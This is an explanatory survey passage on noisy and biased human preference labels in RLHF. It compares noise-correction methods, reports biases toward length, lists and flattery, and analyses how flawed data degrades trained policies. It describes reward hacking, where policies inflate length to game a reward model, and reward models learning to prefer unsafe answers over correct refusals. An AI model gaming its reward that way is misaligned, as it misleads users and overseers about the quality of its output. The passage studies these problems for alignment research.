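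If the estimated flip rate $e$ for a pair exceeds one half, $1-2e$ becomes negative and FA-DPO trains the model towards the response that the annotator rejected. This is needed when errors cluster on certain prompts, and methods that use a single noise rate below one half cannot do it.

The method is limited because different explanations can fit the same labels. Suppose that on pairs of long responses, the more detailed one is labeled as better 42% of the time. This could be because 90% of people prefer it and 60% of the labels have been flipped, since $0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$, or because 42% of people prefer it and no label is wrong. These labels alone aren't enough to tell which is true, so the method depends on the language model having first learned the right pattern from other pairs.

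In experiments on HH Golden with 20% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO was 97% to 99% accurate when the regression had a warm-up period before the two models started to train in turns, and 77% to 85% accurate without it.

### Corrections that set suspect labels aside

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses. It draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Here, the first distribution is the set of labeled responses, and the second is the set of scores that the reward model predicts.

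1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every response in the batch.
3. The method calculates a cost for matching each label with each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two responses' vectors plus the loss between the label and the predicted score.
4. A solver finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the labels, for example 80%, and leaves out the rest.
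5. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose ten nearly identical responses give dangerous advice, and annotators labeled nine of them harmful and one harmless. The solver can match the odd label to a nearby response that the model scores as harmful, but the label and score then disagree, which adds a large penalty. Matching it to a response that the model scores as harmless also adds a large penalty, because that response is far away. Leaving the label out adds a smaller penalty than either match. If annotators had mislabeled seven of the ten, the same reasoning would remove the three correct labels.

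Pan and colleagues keep a share of the labels equal to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate. On HH-RLHF this would discard 39% of the labels, including many that Cleanlab may have flagged only because it was given one response at a time. They tested the method on the three datasets where Cleanlab flagged few labels.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues use their ten reward models similarly but keep every pair. Their loss, LSAM, replaces each label with $\sigma(\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the average margin across the ten models. The target for "That's a tough one" drops from 1 to 0.003, which nearly reverses the label, while the target for the two running questions is almost exactly 0.5. The new reward model largely learns to imitate the average of the old ones, including any errors they share.

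### Results with 0%, 20% and 40% added flips

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested two small language models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. For each prompt, the reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the language model's default response. The table averages the win rates over the four combinations of language model and dataset.

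| Reward model's loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Unbiased | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| URM (likelihood) | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

The likelihood loss did best throughout, and its lead over the ordinary loss grew from 2 points to more than 8. The unbiased loss did worse than the ordinary one without added flips and better with them, as we would expect from a correction that reduces bias but increases variance. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the ordinary reward model's picks were worse than the default response, winning only 43.9% of comparisons with it, while URM's won 58.2%.

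The added flips come on top of errors already in the datasets. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels makes 43% wrong in total, because some flips correct an error. The last column therefore shows results for nearly random labels, with an error rate far higher than any plausible estimate for carefully collected data. The gains without added flips are more relevant to most developers. They were larger on UltraFeedback, where URM raised the win rate from 68.9% to 72.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.3% to 64.6% for Qwen-3-8B.

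Clustered errors change how the methods rank. The next table shows Xu and colleagues' results for Pythia-1B on unflipped test pairs. Their runs without added flips used all of UltraFeedback, including close pairs, so the column for those runs isn't strictly comparable with the two to its right.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% | HH Golden, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
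| DPO with label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| DPO with the unbiased loss | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the methods that assume one noise rate were close to guessing on UltraFeedback, while FA-DPO lost almost nothing. But the test suited FA-DPO very well, because the flips came from a logistic model of the same kind of features that FA-DPO uses to find them. FA-DPO used only the length features in these runs, but length seems to have determined most of the flips, since the predicted and actual flip rates had a correlation of 0.94. Real annotators' errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. Nobody has compared FA-DPO with URM or UDPO on the same flips.

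Pan and colleagues tested only flip rates of 5% to 20%, and they trained a small network on top of an existing reward model. With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's correct labels, 46% in UltraFeedback's and 77% in PKU-SafeRLHF's, compared with 9%, 40% and 64% for ordinary training. The best of 15 other noise-handling methods came close to SelectiveRM, with 28%, 46% and 75%. Most of SelectiveRM's gain over ordinary training came from leaving some labels out, since a version that ignored the similarity between responses reached 28%, 45% and 75%. Pan and colleagues criticize older methods for assuming that errors don't depend on the content, but the flip rates in their own tests depend only on whether the correct label was positive or negative, so they don't show how SelectiveRM handles clustered errors.

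### What each correction has to know

| Method | What developers must supply | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | An amount of smoothing | Only that extreme confidence is harmful |
| Unbiased loss | The noise rate | Every label is equally likely to flip |
| URM and UDPO | A noise rate at least as high as the true one | True preferences are certain, and no kind of pair has more than half its labels wrong |
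| RE-PO | A starting reliability and, ideally, annotators' identities | Each annotator has one error rate, and the model can already recognize most errors |
| RGPO | Labels from several annotators | Reliable annotators and strong consensus are usually right |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict errors | The model learns the right pattern before it learns the errors |
| SelectiveRM | The share of labels to keep | Similar responses deserve similar labels |
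| LSAM | Several trained reward models | Their average is usually right |

All of these methods except label smoothing need information about the errors that the noisy labels alone can't provide. The most direct way to get it is to have careful annotators check a random sample. If they find errors in 16% of 400 pairs, the true rate is probably between 12% and 20%, which is precise enough to set a noise rate. Sorting the errors by type of prompt would also reveal any large cluster. Finding such clusters matters more than knowing the exact rate, because a method that assumes a single noise rate can't correct a group of prompts on which most labels are wrong.

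## Systematic biases in what the labels reward

Checking a random sample of labels reveals errors only if the checkers would have chosen differently from the annotators. If both groups prefer longer answers, the checkers will agree with the labels and miss the bias.

### Why more data doesn't remove a shared bias

Suppose that only correctness matters, but annotators also like length. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the reward

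$$r = 2c + 0.5\,\ell$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words. A correct answer of 50 words has a reward of 2.25, and a wrong answer of 550 words has a reward of 2.75.

A reward model has to estimate the two weights from the labels. Suppose half the pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer, and lengths typically differ by about 100 words. With 100 pairs, the estimated weight on length could easily be anywhere from 0 to 1. With 10,000 pairs, it would almost certainly be between 0.45 and 0.55. The extra data reduce the random error, so the model learns the bias more precisely.

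Randomly flipped labels shrink the weight a reward model puts on correctness, but they don't make it reward length, because they favor short answers as often as long ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites evidence from other kinds of supervised learning that larger datasets don't reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even when annotators don't. Suppose annotators judge only correctness, with occasional errors, and the correct answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. The longer answer then wins about 65% of the time, and a model that can measure length but not correctness will learn a margin of 0.63 in its favor. This bias comes from the selection of pairs rather than from the annotators' judgments. A better mix of pairs would fix it, but wouldn't remove a bias that comes from annotators who prefer longer answers.

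### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs from Skywork's preference data, which many open reward models use. When only one response had a list or similar structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

To see what models had learned, the team made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The team compared the majority choice with the choices of three language-model judges and four reward models trained on Skywork. The models favored the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version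 in 60.1%.

The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% could happen without amplification. When two answers differ only in structure, a reward model that gives structure any positive weight will score the structured one higher every time, even if that weight corresponds exactly to a 65.5% preference. People also liked the structured versions, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

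The team then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, added it to the rejected response and left the label unchanged. After this training, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which the reward models had not overvalued. With 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but penalizing a feature should help only when the model overvalues it.

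### Finding biases without choosing them in advance

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to decide which five features to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features itself. It has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the method subtracts one response's vector from the other's.
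2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features, learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of some quality and negative if response B does.
3. A language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method keeps the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
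4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature $z$ affects the choice while holding the length difference $\ell_\Delta$ constant:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell_\Delta)$$

Suppose a feature is positive when A refuses the request and negative when B does. If $\beta$ is negative, annotators tend to choose the response that doesn't refuse.

The features alone predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, so they captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over random guessing. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices, a language model matched 60% of the explanations to one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

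Naming the features is the weakest step. On average, about 20 of the 32 features got a description that passed the test, and the mean correlation was 0.33, so a description often captures only a small part of what the feature measures. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a worse result for short stories: a language model's descriptions of the twelve strongest features did not measure those features at all. Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying pairs before acting on a description.

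### What seven datasets reward

The team applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the change in a response's predicted win rate when it has the feature, compared with when the other response has it.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
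|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
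| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some tastes conflict across datasets. Users of Reddit and LMArena (now Arena) liked flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF's annotators disliked them. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture will learn a compromise, as happened with the two sets of instructions in HH-RLHF.

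A dataset can reveal a preference for some quality only if the two responses differ in that quality. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so the responses differed more in substance. Developers can check whether their pairs vary in the ways they care about before paying for any labels.

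When Movva's team read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that responses had brought up the subject where it wasn't relevant. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. But a reward model might learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a related method that could help. It groups similar pairs, measures which features the chosen responses in each group have, and compares each group with the rest of the data.

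#### Votes against refusals

The strongest preference in LMArena was against refusals. The team read pairs that scored high on this feature and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. A preference for sexual content remained even after the team removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

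The team then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited dataset. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The original model scored below chance because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

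Arena also uses these votes to rank models. When the team recalculated the ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Turning labels into written principles

In constitutional AI, developers ask a language model to judge responses by a list of written principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from a set of labels and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

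A language model first proposes rules that could explain the choice in each labeled pair, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each rule to each pair, recording which response the rule favors or marking the rule as irrelevant. The method keeps rules that match more labels than they contradict and apply to at least 10% of pairs, and the best few of these form the constitution.

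The team reversed every label in a sample of AlpacaEval to check that a constitution described the labels and not the language model's own preferences. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one derived from 65 other pairs. A constitution made little difference on the original labels, because GPT-4o already matched most of them.

The team also generated 400 candidate principles from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, picked those that suggested a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs.

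| Principle: select the response that | Labels matched, Chatbot Arena | Labels matched, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The preference for overly long responses is slight, but the principle about length applied to 97% of pairs in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The principle about numbered lists applied to 46% of pairs in Chatbot Arena and 18% in PRISM.

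Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles for each dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of the 50 principles. On LMArena, the principles did not include the dislike of refusals or the preference for formatted text. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, the principles did at least as well as the features. The limit of ten may explain some of the omissions, since Findeis found the preference for numbered lists in Chatbot Arena with a larger search.

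Written principles tend to be broader, but developers can edit them and use them to label new pairs. Neither method shows why annotators made their choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well.

### Language models as annotators

Language models give more repeatable labels than most people. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge's verdicts were consistent across repeated trials 86% of the time, while different judge models agreed 76% of the time. In the small test-retest study described earlier, people repeated their choices 68% of the time, though they were comparing different responses from those the models judged.

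Repeatable labels are especially helpful when there are few of them. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a language model estimated what share of a group would find a text toxic. One estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from members of the group. But averaging labels from 50 people reduces the variance to a fiftieth if their errors are independent, while asking the same model 50 times doesn't remove its bias.

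Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make two offers equally attractive. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, the two should be equally attractive when the first costs $50 more. The models' answers to the two kinds of question often conflicted, and averaging repeated answers removed the random variation but not the conflict.

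A language-model judge can agree with people most of the time and still have a systematic bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong judges matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts matched each other. The remaining disagreements could still all favor the longer response. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their three language-model judges preferred flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose them about half the time.

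Position bias is the easiest bias to correct. *The Coin Flip Judge?* notes that a preference for the first response can remain after averaging over repeated trials. Showing each pair in both orders gives both responses the same advantage, so the bias largely cancels out. Swapping the order doesn't correct for length or style bias, because each response keeps its length and style in either position.

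#### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether judges are less susceptible to style when they score one answer at a time. They recorded which of two responses to an MT-Bench question a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. They counted a flip when the judge then preferred the rewritten response. In a separate test, the judges compared responses that followed formatting instructions equally well, so the right verdict was a tie.

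| Judge | Flips, comparing pairs | Flips, single scores | Ties, comparing pairs | Ties, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

When the judges directly compared two equally good responses, they almost always chose one over the other, and style was one of the few differences they could base that choice on.

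In a further test, the team took responses that broke one or more formatting instructions and made them more assertive. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when they compared these with correct responses, but hardly changed when they scored each response separately. This suggests that the low rate of flips with single scores is not just because the scores are too coarse to register small changes.

Formatting rules are easy to check in a single answer, though. For open-ended questions, scoring answers one at a time may produce so many ties that few pairs are left for training. The judges were open models from 2024, and newer models may be less easily distracted.

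### Correcting a model annotator with a few human labels

Suppose a language model labels 50,000 pairs and picks the longer response in 70% of them. People label 500 of the same pairs and pick the longer response in 58%, while the model picks it in 70% of those 500. Subtracting the 12-point difference from the model's overall rate gives an estimate of 58% for how often people would pick the longer response across all 50,000 pairs. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also uses a human-labeled sample to correct a biased judge's evaluation results.

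Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the idea to training. At each step, they compute three gradients: $g_H$ from human labels on a small batch, $g_M$ from the model's labels on that same batch, and $G_M$ from the model's labels on a much larger batch. They then combine them:

$$g = a\,g_H + b\,G_M + (1-a-b)\,g_M$$

With $a = b = 1$, this is $G_M + (g_H - g_M)$, which subtracts the model's estimated bias in full. Earlier methods always set $a$ to 1. The result is unbiased but noisy because the correction depends on a few human labels. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, training relies entirely on the model.

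ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. If the model's labels are unlimited, the best weight is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the model's bias, $n$ is the number of human labels in the batch, and $S$ is the variance per human label that the model's labels can't account for. Suppose $B = 0.1$, $S = 1$ and $n = 100$. Then $a^* = 0.5$. Full correction and full trust would each have an expected squared error of 0.01, and the best mixture has half that. In practice nobody knows $B$, so the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training.

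The team tested this on the Skywork data, keeping 5% of the original labels as the human labels and using a model to label the rest. They trained only the output layer of a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Model annotator | Annotator's own accuracy | Human labels only | Both kinds pooled | Earlier unbiased method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
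| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained output layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align won every comparison, but two rows raise doubts about the explanation. In the first row, the annotator is itself a reward model and is more accurate than any model trained on its labels, so a developer would do better to use it directly. In the last row, the annotator performs at chance, yet ABC-Align gains 5 points over human labels alone. That gain can't come from information about people's preferences, because the annotator's labels contain none. It may come from a side effect, such as smaller training steps that reduce overfitting, and the same effect could account for part of the gain in the other rows.

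The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it can remove a model's extra preference for lists but will preserve any preference for them that the annotators share.

### When a shared taste is a bias

Preferring a list is reasonable if the list is easier to use. Developers can test this by showing people two versions with the same content. In Bharadwaj's test, people preferred the structured version, so the preference is worth learning, though not everyone shares it. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs, and no other preference they measured varied as much from person to person. Letting the weight on this one feature differ between annotators improved predictions of their other choices, but only by about one point of AUROC after 16 conversations.

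Length is harder to judge because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two ways to make reward models less sensitive to length: balancing response lengths in the data, and separating length from quality inside the model. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some recent reward models have overcorrected and now penalize length. It proposes that length should not affect how equally correct answers are scored. This is a sensible standard for the school mathematics problems in its tests, where a correct answer can be one line or nearly 500 words. It's harder to apply to a request for advice, where extra detail may be what the person wanted.

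Votes also don't show how carefully people read. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public comparison site, warns that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses. It concludes that these effects are hard to separate from real preferences when people can ask anything. One way to separate them would be to point out the errors in a long answer and ask the same people to choose again. Those who switch were using length as a shortcut, so their first choice shouldn't count as a preference for length.

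The dislike of refusals would probably survive that test. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations in which the same model had refused one request and answered a nearly identical one. The estimates were precise for 13 combinations of model and conversation log. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites an earlier analysis of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other responses.

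These users knew what they wanted, so their votes against refusals aren't label noise. But some of them were asking for help with something illegal, which could harm people who had no vote. Developers who reverse those labels are overruling a real preference, and they need to decide which requests justify that. If they reversed the label on every refusal, they would also reward the model for turning down harmless questions.

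## What flawed data does to the trained policy

Many of the experiments so far measured only the reward model. Flawed data can reduce the quality of a policy trained with that model much more than it reduces the model's accuracy.

### Win rates from 5% to 50% noise

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how the damage grows with the noise rate. They used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering the helpfulness prompts in HH-RLHF. To get correct labels, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth (a "gold reward model").

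A language model with 770 million parameters then generated eight responses to each prompt, which the team grouped into four pairs. The gold model labeled the pairs, and the team added noise and used the resulting data to train the small model with DPO. The win rate is the share of new prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's response higher than a response from the same model before DPO.

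The experiments used three kinds of noise. Random noise flips each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a setting that controls how erratic the choices are. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each response's score before the comparison, as an imprecise reward model might. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, most errors fall on pairs with similar scores.

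At noise rates below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Policies trained with 45% noise still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50% noise, where the labels are random, training made the model worse.

This curve may arise because noise acts like a loss of data. By the earlier calculation for slight preferences, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is about as informative as a clean dataset 16% of its size. That falls to 4% when 40% are flipped, and to only 1% at 45%. If the dataset is large, losing most of it may barely hurt the policy, but the policy gets much worse once most of the remainder is gone too.

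At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. Dropping every pair on which the gold model was less than 80% confident of the winner removed more than half the data. This filter helped when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, but not when it was random. It therefore helped because it removed wrong labels, not simply because it removed close pairs. A developer has no gold model to filter with, so a real filter would presumably work less well. Increasing the KL penalty or dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) did not reduce the damage, and sometimes added to it.

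These policies were tiny by current standards. The same gold model supplied the labels and graded the results, so any bias it had learned counted as correct. DPO has no separate reward model, so the experiment also can't show what happens when a policy is optimized for a long time against a flawed one.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained policies against a separate reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also ran DPO, and they used models with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference responses. The table combines their results for ordinary training on HH-RLHF.

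| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | – | 60.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy, RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | – | 64.4% |
| Win rate with DPO, helpfulness | 86.0% | 83.5% | – | – |
| Win rate with PPO, helpfulness | 74.3% | – | 48.7% | – |

With DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the policy's score by 2.5 points, which fits the flat part of the curve that Gao, Alon and Metzler found. With PPO, flipping 30% lowered the score by almost 26 points. At that noise rate, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF presumably fell by between 2 and 8 points, judging by the results at the noise rates just above and below it.

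Another reward model also scored the PPO policies' responses during training. With clean labels the scores kept improving, but with noisy labels they fell late in training, and the policy moved further from its starting point. This is one comparison at one noise rate, so the size of the loss may differ in other settings.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for a variant of DPO. As the researchers added label noise, the variant's accuracy on test pairs rose slightly while its win rate fell.

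### Over-optimization

A policy can get worse during optimization even when every label is correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs without noise. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. At first the gold score rose along with the smaller model's score, but later it fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking.

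They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks its favorite. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true reward rises at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more responses raises the reward model's score but lowers the true reward.

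Training the reward model on more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Using four times as many pairs helped substantially, but going over the same pairs four times instead of once made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models learned almost nothing. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping the policy's training earlier, although the team warns that this finding may depend on the training settings.

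#### How far the data allow a policy to go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. If $M$ is that number and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma_R \sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of true rewards among responses and $p$ is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data can't help anyone find a response better than the best of those. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma_R\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average, and selecting it uses a KL divergence of roughly $\ln N$. Going beyond the limit that the data set gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

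This limit rises slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing the data from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 10%.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters picked from up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. The highest true reward grew with the square root of $\log M$, as the theory predicts. The same kind of curve still fit well when Bradley-Terry noise made 33.6% of the labels wrong, but this concerns only the curve's shape and doesn't show how much the noise reduced the reward. The team didn't train any policies and suggests that as future work.

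#### Random errors and errors that a policy can exploit

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also explain why simple random error can't be the whole cause of over-optimization. Suppose a response's score is its true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. A response with score $s$ then has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

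If the error varies as much as the true reward, a response with a score of 4 is worth about 2 on average, and one with a score of 6 about 3. Optimization then produces half the improvement that the scores suggest, but a higher score is still better on average. Since the gold score in the experiments eventually fell, the reward model must have made errors of another kind, such as occasional very large ones or ones linked to features that the policy can easily produce.

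The earlier example of annotators who like length shows how a policy can use such a feature. Their reward was 2 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for every hundred words, and the answers in a pair typically differed by about a hundred words. A wrong answer has to be more than 400 words longer than the correct one to win, so the reward model would rank the correct answer first on almost every such pair, and a test on similar pairs would hardly reveal the bias.

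A policy isn't restricted to such pairs. It can get the 2 points for correctness only once, and after that it can raise its score only by writing more. A thousand extra words add 5 points, so with a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, for every extra hundred words. The resulting answers may be far longer than any that annotators compared, so nothing in the data corrects the score.

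Over-optimization also occurs in DPO, even though DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods. Smaller models relied more heavily on length. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

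#### Attempts to reduce it

One remedy is to use several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained such ensembles on data with 25% label noise and ran PPO for 10,000 steps. With a small KL penalty, the policies stayed close to their best performance throughout. This should work for errors that differ between reward models. If all of the models learned the same preference for length from the same labels, comparing their scores would not reveal the error.

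Another approach tries to make the reward model ignore such features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from a small number of non-negative factors and pushes the weights of unreliable ones toward zero. On test pairs whose worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for this one.

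It is less clear whether this produces better policies. Duan's team trained two 8-billion-parameter policies and reported average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models on eight benchmarks. But averaging the paper's individual scores gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and most of the 7.5-point gain comes from a single trivia test. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, one of the trained policies beat its starting model 50% to 22%, with the rest ties. That doesn't show how the policy compares with one trained using an ordinary reward model.

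### Small margins and slow training

Noise also weakens the training signal. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by $e^{m/\tau}$, where $m$ is the reward margin. If $\tau = 0.5$, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by about 55. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the margin to 0.63 and the factor to 3.5.

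Flipped labels shrink the margins between rewards, and a developer can partly compensate by rescaling the rewards or lowering the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. But flips shrink large margins more than small ones, which rescaling can't undo, and scaling up the rewards also amplifies the reward model's accidental errors. This may be why the policy that Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained on noisy labels moved further from its starting point, when a weaker signal alone should have moved it less.

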